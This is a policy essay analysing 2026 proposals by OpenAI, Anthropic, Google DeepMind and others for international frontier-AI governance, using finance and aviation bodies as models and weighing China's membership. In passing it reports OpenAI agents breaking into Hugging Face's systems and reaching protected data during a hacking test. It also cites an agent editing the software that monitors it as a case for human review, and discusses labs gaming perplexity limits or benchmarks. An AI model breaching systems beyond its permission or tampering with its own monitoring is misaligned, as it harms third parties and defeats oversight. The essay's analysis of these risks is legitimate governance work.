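The blueprint would have made Chinese membership harder to negotiate. OpenAI asked for stronger export controls with fewer loopholes, and called the American lead in compute "a frontier safety strategy". It also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier models that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. That rule would apply to American models too, but their developers already had testing agreements with CAISI.

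### What OpenAI wanted from Congress in return

OpenAI asked Congress to override state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal law covered the same risks. It called this "reverse federalism", because states would try out rules that Congress later adopted nationally. It cited recent laws and bills in California, New York and Illinois as examples.

OpenAI's new blueprint was a better offer than the one it made in 2025, when Lehane wanted protection from state laws in exchange for voluntary testing. The blueprint would replace state rules with binding federal ones, including annual outside audits and penalties for companies that did not comply. OpenAI also opposed giving developers blanket protection from liability.

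Overriding the states would still be risky. If Congress passed a weak law, or passed a strong one and then underfunded CAISI, California could no longer fill the gap. OpenAI answered that the state laws should be the foundation of a federal law, "not its endpoint", and that it would support further state action in the meantime. It did so in September, endorsing four more California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support. They covered independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. The endorsements are decent evidence that OpenAI was not simply trying to get rid of state rules, though it still preferred one national rulebook.

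### An organization that could slow development

In a policy agenda on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported a leading American role in setting international standards. It listed "international governance bodies" among more ambitious ideas that policymakers should start to consider.

Five days later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were more direct in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organization to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defenses could keep up. They did not say who would lead or join it, and did not mention China. But they blamed commercial and national competition for making restraint difficult, and an organization without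 China would leave out the main national competitor.

The essay's "ultimately" would have to mean fairly soon, because Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, 21 months later. The IAEA got a working legal basis about three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech, and even then it had few inspection duties. The essay did not explain how governments would move faster this time, or how the organization would make a lab slow down. OpenAI's 2023 essay had at least proposed inspections and limits on deployment.

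The essay's timing also raised questions about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI announced the same day that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI’s “third phase” and IPO-day priorities*, though the company warned that the sale "may be a while" away. A promise to slow down would not normally attract investors, but a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt OpenAI much less than one it undertook alone. It might even help OpenAI, because no rival could overtake it and every lab could spend less on training. The timing alone therefore doesn't show whether the essay was sincere.

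Lehane gave OpenAI's fullest answer to such suspicions in September. He argued that frontier labs already "largely set their own rules", so public standards would reduce their power, and that the new duties should fall on a handful of rich labs rather than on startups. This addresses the worry about crushing small companies, but shared limits could still protect those few rich labs from one another.

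### The G7 and the *Financial Times*

At a G7 lunch on 17 June, Lehane spoke of "democratic countries". All seven members are democracies, so the phrase suited the occasion and is weak evidence of a decision to exclude China. Still, it was a change from May, when Eastland quoted him about having "countries around the world, including China" take part.

Altman wrote in the *Financial Times* on 1 July and set a different condition for membership. According to SiliconANGLE, he proposed a "US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis" of capabilities and risks, and give access to the technology to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Altman thought it could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs".

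Under these terms, a country would qualify by its behavior rather than its political system, so China could in principle join. This was much more open than Lehane's plan of March 2025, which ranked countries by their commitment to democratic AI. However, OpenAI could not guarantee access on its own. The Commerce Department had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model only the day before, and it could presumably restrict an OpenAI model too. China would also have had to accept an odd bargain, in which it could use American models while in good standing, but OpenAI would be lobbying for tighter controls on the chips China needed to build its own.

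### Lehane's posts of July and September

On 15 July, in OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane presented state and federal rules as groundwork for a US-led global framework. He wanted a system that could deliver the most capable models to the government, critical infrastructure, "allies, and trusted partners". He also warned against asking states to make national security decisions. In August, OpenAI wrote that American leadership abroad "starts with getting our own house in order".

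By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking the government to slow AI development, and Altman had agreed with it. Trump objected that China could overtake the US if the US slowed down, according to Gizmodo.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. This was a U-turn from OpenAI's position in 2025, but it was less sudden than the headline of Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) suggested, because OpenAI had already asked for compulsory evaluations in June.

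The post's international proposals were newer. Lehane wanted compatible approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk, keeping humans in control and deciding when development "should slow or stop". He wrote that a lab should slow down if it could not otherwise meet a safety standard. He assumed that the US would lead, provided it first set credible rules at home. He did not mention China or say which countries would belong.

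That omission is awkward because his proposal could hardly work without China. A country can benefit from adopting a common test on its own, but a rule that stops American labs while Chinese labs continue would confirm Trump's objection. *Gizmodo* concluded that the US government was unlikely to take a slowdown seriously unless it included China.

Lehane also said OpenAI would work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards without waiting for governments, starting with how companies monitor their own models. He said these standards would add to federal law, not replace it. OpenAI was already taking part in Appia, an effort to make safety practices compatible between organizations and countries, as its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes. Lehane also wanted companies to notify an organization promptly in writing if their models broke into its systems and reached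 protected data, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July.

### The standards proposal of 21 September

*Building standards for the next phase of AI* was OpenAI's most detailed plan for an international arrangement. OpenAI published it two days before Altman spoke to the Security Council and three days before Xi arrived at the White House. In it, OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models, including standards for recursive self-improvement (RSI). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and national industry bodies would run the process, with advice from universities, independent experts, and developers of both open and closed models.

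OpenAI suggested building on the AI safety institutes of ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. Constantin reported three subjects the standards could cover.

**Measuring recursive self-improvement.** Companies would report their progress toward self-improving AI and how much research AI was doing autonomously inside the company. At present, two honest companies could describe the same situation very differently. Suppose a lab has 100 research tasks, of which 60 would each take a person one hour and 40 would each take six hours. If AI agents complete only the short tasks, the lab can report that AI does 60% of its tasks or 20% of its work, measured in hours. Governments couldn't compare labs or set a threshold until every lab measured this the same way.

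The standards would identify which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. An agent that adjusts a routine training setting probably shouldn't have to wait for a person, but an agent that edits the software monitoring it should. Cases between these are harder to classify, and a company in a hurry has a reason to label them routine.

OpenAI proposed that countries use the same severity levels and the same methods for tracking and reporting incidents. An OpenAI official said the company wanted standards for incidents in tests before a model's release as well as for those in the real world (Curi 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). The Hugging Face breach was both, since it began in an internal test of the agents' hacking ability. A reporting system that treated test incidents as internal matters would not have covered it.

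This third subject could involve China even if China never joined the group. Washington and Beijing agreed that week to warn each other about AI incidents, but had not said publicly which incidents would count. Curi expected industry recommendations to strongly influence how the US coordinated with China. If American officials used OpenAI's severity levels for the bilateral channel, Beijing would have to negotiate over definitions that others had drafted.

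### From inspection to voluntary standards

OpenAI wrote that the standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. Unlike the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023, the September arrangement could not inspect labs or restrict their models.

OpenAI answered that countries already share technical standards in aviation and financial stability without giving up national authority. It also wanted binding rules at home, so under its plan international experts would agree on the methods and national laws would enforce them. The standards would cover "safeguard sufficiency", among other things. If experts agreed on what counted as sufficient, any government could make meeting that standard a condition of release.

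This order is reasonable, and it was probably the only version the Trump administration might have considered. But it leaves the countries with frontier labs free to ignore the standards. If Congress never acted, even an excellent AI law in Kenya would give Kenya no say over what a lab in San Francisco built for its own use. OpenAI's proposals have narrowed since 2023. Its comparison with aviation helps explain the change, but is a weaker justification for it when the risks are ones the company itself calls catastrophic.

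The company's case for American leadership would not reassure Beijing. OpenAI pointed to America's technical lead and its "privileged global network position" in areas such as finance, trade and defense. It said countries would also compete over whose AI others adopted, and that whoever led "realistic cooperation" might win. *Gizmodo* read this as an argument, probably meant to persuade Washington, that setting the standards would help the US beat China. *Gizmodo* also doubted that other governments would accept American leadership after Trump's trade disputes with allies.

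China's absence from the list of ten looks deliberate. OpenAI didn't limit the list to members of the existing network, since it included India, which is not a member. India has a national institute, while China has an association that describes itself as the counterpart to one. The list also includes Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, so OpenAI didn't apply a strict test of democracy. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI chose countries the US government would be comfortable working with. Still, it presented the ten institutes as something to build on, not as a final membership list.

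### Agreed limits on superintelligence

By October OpenAI had promised to go beyond standards. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, mostly about cybersecurity, said the company would soon publish proposals for "pacing the frontier". These would combine collective action by the labs with government measures and international collaboration.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wanted the labs themselves to agree on the limits.

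OpenAI argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control" if it was vastly beyond human understanding. The company said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and called this a commitment "every frontier lab should be willing to make", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The limits could rise as people became more confident in safety methods and as human abilities grew.

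The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right if each lab decides whether its own safeguards are adequate, because a company could then raise its limit whenever it wanted to. If an independent body decides, the limit could be very strict, and the system would amount to the licensing that OpenAI had ruled out for its September standards.

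The idea revives the yearly cap on capability growth that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 without saying how to measure that growth. In 2026 Pachocki suggested measuring it by perplexity.

### How perplexity works

Language models work by predicting the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how surprised a model is, on average, by what actually comes next. If the model gives the correct pieces the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

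perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose two models read "At sea level, water" and have to predict the next four words.

| Next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
| boils | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| at | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| degrees | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| All four, multiplied | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

Model A's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words, and model B's are as uncertain as a choice between two. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. An agreement could set a minimum perplexity, and a lab whose model reached it would have to stop until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough for the next step.

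A limit on perplexity has some advantages over a limit on computing, which becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Perplexity measures what the model has learned, however efficiently the developer trained it. Developers also track it during training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit instead of discovering afterward that the model had passed it.

The labs would have to agree on how to calculate it, because models divide text into pieces in different ways. If two models both gave the phrase above a probability of 1/256, but one divided it into four pieces and the other into eight, the first would score 4 and the second 2. Counting characters instead of pieces fixes this. The test text would also have to be new, since a model could have memorized anything already on the internet.

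Perplexity is harder to connect to human ability. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, even models that were poor at most jobs, so a limit "relative to people" can't be set by directly comparing the two on this task. Somebody would have to decide which perplexity corresponds to a system too far beyond human understanding, and there is no obvious way to do that before building one.

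### Getting around a perplexity limit

A lab could obey a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable, for example through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. After a model has learned to predict text, developers can have it attempt thousands of programming problems and reward the solutions that work. The model may become a much better programmer without getting any better at predicting ordinary text, and it may even get worse at it. The limit would then change how labs improved their models but do little to slow the improvement.

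A lab could game the measure without much skill by adding a final step that spreads model B's probabilities more evenly, which would raise its perplexity from 2 toward 4. The model would still rank the possible words in the same order, and the lab could remove the step before using the model. Inspectors with access to the model might catch this, but an agreement between companies does not give anyone the right to inspect.

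Perplexity is too weak to be the only measure in an agreement, but it could still be one of several, alongside tests of what finished models can do.

The labs would also risk breaking antitrust law, because they are competitors agreeing to hold back their products. In June OpenAI had asked for legal certainty so that labs could share information about threats, test methods and incidents, but an agreement to limit capability goes well beyond sharing information.

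### Did OpenAI drop China?

| Proposal | Who would lead | Who would belong | What it could do | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, 2 June | The US would help shape it | Democratic nations | Share measurements; later, help check agreed safeguards | No role; tighter export controls |
| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | Not stated | Not stated | Coordinate a slowdown | Not mentioned |
| *Financial Times*, 1 July | The US | Countries and companies that follow the rules | Set standards, assess risks, give access to AI | Could qualify in principle |
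| Lehane, 15 July | The US | Allies and trusted partners would get access | Build on state and federal rules | Not among those named for access |
| Lehane, 9 September | The US, by implication | Not stated | Set common tests and standards for slowing or stopping | Not mentioned |
| Standards, 21 September | The US | Ten countries' institutes as a base | Write voluntary standards | Not among the ten |
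| Limits, 30 November | The labs | Every frontier lab | Agree on limits to capability | Chinese labs not excluded by the principle |

OpenAI left Chinese membership open. It does not appear to have withdrawn Lehane's remark, and Altman's July forum had a condition that China could in principle meet. But OpenAI did not describe a later stage at which China would join, so "postponed" would overstate its commitment. The September standards taken alone are consistent with OpenAI having dropped the idea of Chinese membership, but the other proposals are not.

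When OpenAI proposed shared tests and information, it usually named democracies or American partners. When it proposed slowing AI down, it spoke of the world or of every frontier lab, because a slowdown that leaves out some labs makes little sense. If American labs stopped at an agreed limit for a year while Chinese labs, eight months behind, kept advancing at their usual pace, the Chinese labs would reach that limit four months before the pause ended. If they had not signed the agreement, they could continue past the limit.

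This gives China a reason to sign early, since the limit would not restrict its labs until they caught up. It also gives OpenAI a reason to invite China before the standards are finished. If the US and ten partners decide how to measure self-improving AI and what counts as an adequate safeguard, China will be asked to limit its most advanced models under rules it did not help write.

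## Designs based on finance, aviation and licensing

China already belongs to the bodies that write international rules for banks and airlines. These bodies agree on standards but can't fine a bank or ground a plane. National regulators enforce the standards, and countries check on one another. In 2026 several politicians and AI companies looked to finance and aviation for alternatives to a body like the IAEA, though most of their designs start with an American regulator and leave the international part for later.

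### The Financial Stability Board

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly compared the forum Altman wanted to the Financial Stability Board at the G7 lunch on 17 June. Both accounts of the remark come from OpenAI. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) cited an OpenAI official, and Hemmadi (2026) cited Lehane. The remark is plausible, since Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018. Three days before the lunch, he had also compared reliance on a few AI models to the links between banks in 2008, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Semafor did not report any design Carney gave for the forum, so the board itself is the best guide to what he had in mind.

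The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and consults about 70 more through regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Members are not bound by a treaty, and they decide by consensus and take on no legal obligations under the board's charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012). But they promise to carry out international standards and to let other members review how well they have done so. The board's *About the FSB* describes the method as "moral suasion and peer pressure".

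For example, after the 2008 crisis the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators that works alongside the board, set a minimum for how much of its own money a bank must have to absorb losses. The minimum is 4.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets needs at least $9 billion. Governments then wrote the standard into national law. If a bank falls short, its own country's supervisor can stop it from paying dividends or even close it.

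In an AI version, the national institutes might agree that every frontier model should be tested for whether it can help with biological weapons. Each government would then make the test compulsory at home, and the members would review one another's enforcement.

China could join a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board more easily than most of the other proposed bodies. The board's 2018 membership list includes China's finance ministry, central bank and banking regulator. China wouldn't have to admit foreign inspectors, and because members decide by consensus, it could block a decision just as the US could. The US could still lead for a while, as it did when an American, Randal Quarles, succeeded Mark Carney as the board's chair.

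The board's history also fits OpenAI's later proposals, which mostly named democracies. The board grew out of a forum that the G7 set up in 1999, and China joined when the G20 countries enlarged it ten years later. A small group of mostly rich democracies can evidently admit China later, though in this case it took a worldwide financial crisis.

Peer pressure is weakest against powerful members. In December 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU kept the main exemptions they had criticized. Finance also has advantages that AI lacks. Bank supervisors had legal powers and experienced inspectors long before the board existed, whereas CAISI still depends on companies' consent. Investors care whether a bank is sound, so weak rules in its country can raise its borrowing costs. AI customers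 don't reliably punish weak safeguards. In July, for example, Hugging Face chose a less restricted Chinese model.

In August the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter on frontier AI in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned finance ministers about cyber risks and asked authorities to support the safe release of models. American and Chinese officials could therefore discuss at least the danger to banks at the board, without creating a new body.

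### How countries enforce aviation rules

OpenAI's September standards plan also cited aviation. International aviation rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states. Unlike the finance board, ICAO is based on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. The US hosted the conference that wrote the treaty, but the Soviet Union did not attend and joined only in 1970, so the system ran for more than two decades without Washington's main rival.

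ICAO's Council needs a two-thirds vote to adopt standards on matters from pilots' licenses to runway lights. A standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. A country that can't or won't follow one must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, which officials call filing a difference, and ICAO informs the others. Countries have to accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crews only if the rules behind those certificates are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum, and may otherwise turn the plane away.

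Since 1999 ICAO has also audited its members. The auditors examine a country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors and how it licenses airlines. They assess the regulator rather than the airlines. ICAO publishes scores, and it warns other governments if it finds a serious danger that the country hasn't fixed.

In early 2015 ICAO auditors found that Thai regulators had not properly checked airlines before licensing them, and the agency publicly flagged the country that June. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and in December the US barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the US. Thailand changed its rules and re-examined its airlines. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, but the US kept its own restriction until 2025. ICAO had no power to ground airlines, but its audit gave other governments a reason to act, and Thailand had to respond because its airlines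 needed to land abroad.

An AI organization could audit national regulators in the same way. If auditors found that a country's institute approved models without testing them, other countries could stop that country's labs from selling to their citizens. Filing differences might also help keep both the US and China in the organization, because a government could openly reject a test for loss of control, for instance, and still be a member.

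But a government can't keep people from downloading an open-weight model as easily as it can keep a foreign plane from landing. Airlines are also easier to replace than frontier labs. Japanese travelers could fly to Bangkok with another airline, but a country that refused the best American model might find nothing as good. ICAO's standards apply to international flights, and AI standards with the same scope would not cover a lab that used a dangerous model only in its own offices.

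### Anthropic's plan for licensing

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also looked to aviation, but chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, as his model. The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before an American airline can carry passengers in it, and can ground the type later if it proves dangerous. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that frontier models should likewise go through tests and audits, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

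Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation alongside the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results, assess their overall risk at least every six months, and regularly let an independent evaluator examine their most capable models and publish a review.

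The financial thresholds would spare startups, but they could also exempt a lab with modest revenue that trains a model at ten times the computing threshold. Training that model would take 10²⁶ operations, which 29,000 chips could perform in 100 days. If the lab could rent the chips at $2 an hour each, the run would cost about $140 million.

The framework is also less like the FAA than the essay suggests. Anthropic firmly recommends penalties for failing to carry out a required evaluation, rising with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue, but it presents the power to block models as only one of several possible approaches. With that power, an agency could ban a violator from releasing further models until it corrected the problem, but could restrict models already in use only in extreme cases. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only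 on a fixed list of violations. Days after the essay, the Commerce Department sent a letter cutting off Mythos and Fable, which is a good argument for limits like these.

Private evaluators could be a weak point. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. Anthropic expects some companies to look for lenient evaluators, so it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. In its review of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently.

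Anthropic's framework does not include an international body. The company wrote it mainly for the US government and invited other countries to adapt it. Separately, Anthropic supports a "global evaluation ecosystem" of private testers and capable governments.

In his essay, Amodei proposes a much more ambitious international plan, in which a coalition of democracies would coordinate safety rules, share AI's economic benefits and defend one another. Members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs. The coalition would gradually admit less like-minded countries that met its standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join".

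China would find those terms very hard to accept. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, so Beijing would need to change how it governs as well as how it tests models. Amodei wants tighter export controls on China in the meantime. The plan makes sense as a way to keep democracies ahead, but it offers little basis for an early agreement with Beijing. Amodei thinks stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to look "less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials".

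### Google DeepMind's standards body

On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American AI standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for brokers. FINRA's members fund it and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. FINRA has power because US law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and it can fine or expel members.

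Hassabis wanted the AI body's board to include independent experts and open-source representatives, and most of its funding to come from industry. The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether it was open or closed. This would close the gap in Anthropic's financial thresholds, but it would also give labs a reason to make their models do badly on the benchmarks.

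Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The tests would cover hacking and biological threats, and could look for signs of deception. Labs would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so developers couldn't train models on the answers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

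Hassabis hoped his proposal would be a starting point for shared international standards, but did not describe an international institution. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found only one reason in the proposal for foreign companies to submit to American approval, which was access to the US market. That would persuade a company in Paris or Seoul, but it would matter much less to a Chinese lab that gives its models away.

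Hassabis wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The new authority would certify outside auditors and set standards for tests and incident reports. The reports did not explain what the authority could do to a lab that broke the rules.

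Without government backing, a body run by the labs would lack FINRA's power to make companies obey. Critics also disagree about whether the labs would make the rules too burdensome or too weak. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had welcomed common standards after the G7 lunch. By September he was accusing the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He competes with them, so he has reason to fear rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The advocacy group ARI worries about weak rules. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". A body run by the biggest labs could well impose paperwork that burdens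 small rivals and also set tests that the labs themselves can easily pass.

### Brookings' conditions

Tom Wheeler's *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 1 July 2026) had already suggested how governments could avoid this. Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thought the G7 should accept the companies' offer of common standards only if the standards were enforceable and governments and civil society helped write them. He expected the companies to prefer purely technical standards, which would give "the appearance of accountability but without substance". His own list included audits of how the companies behave in the market and access to computing power for outside developers.

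Wheeler's best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty either, but it publishes a blacklist, and banks around the world become wary of dealing with the countries on it. China has been a member since 2007. (His other example, the Basel Committee, dates from 1974 and was not a G7 response to the 2008 crisis, though he is right that national regulators enforce its rules.)

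A blacklist would give an AI body more force than peer pressure alone, at least against smaller countries. The members seem very unlikely to put the United States on it. Wheeler's competition rules would slow the negotiations, because a government that supports tests for biological weapons may not want to settle developers' access to computing power at the same time. He does not discuss Chinese membership.

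### What happens if a lab skips a test

Suppose every member country has agreed that labs must test whether new models can help people make biological weapons. A South Korean lab releases a model without running the test.

| Design | Who finds out | Who acts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board | The Korean regulator; peer reviewers later, if at all | The Korean regulator | Penalties under Korean law; criticism from other members |
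| Civil aviation | The Korean regulator; international auditors, if its oversight is poor | The Korean regulator, then other governments | Korean penalties; other countries may refuse the lab's models |
| Anthropic's framework, as Korean law | A national agency, from missing reports, an evaluator or a whistleblower | The agency, possibly through a court | Fines; possibly a ban on further releases |
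| Amodei's coalition | Members' regulators | Not specified | Not specified; members could withhold chips |
| Hassabis's body | The body, if it never received the model | Nobody at first; later, presumably the US government | At first, embarrassment; later, no US release |
| The labs' own authority | Possibly a certified auditor | Not announced | Not announced |
| Wheeler's conditions | Auditors | Governments | Penalties under national law, or a blacklist |

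A skipped test is fairly easy to detect because its result is missing. Anthropic's rules would normally require a lab to publish a summary of its tests when it releases a model, but only if the model is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, than the lab's earlier ones. A lab that claimed neither was true might hide the omission until its next six-monthly report. The rules would also require labs to report serious incidents within 15 days, but a skipped test is not on Anthropic's list of incidents.

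If the Korean government protected the lab, members of a finance-style board could do little except complain. Under aviation-style rules, members could refuse the lab's models. Hassabis's body wouldn't need Korea's cooperation once its tests were compulsory, because the US could keep the model off its own market. An agency like the IAEA would report Korea to the Security Council and wait for it to act.

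An American or Chinese lab would be harder to punish. In aviation, a country can ground a plane before the manufacturer's home regulator does, as China did with the 737 MAX two days before the US. But Chinese airlines had bought that plane, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Beijing would have no sales to stop. Washington could keep American companies from hosting a Chinese lab's open models, but the lab might lose little revenue. The US could withhold chips and China could withhold rare earths, but both already do this in their wider trade disputes, so doing it to punish a lab for skipping a test could start another dispute.
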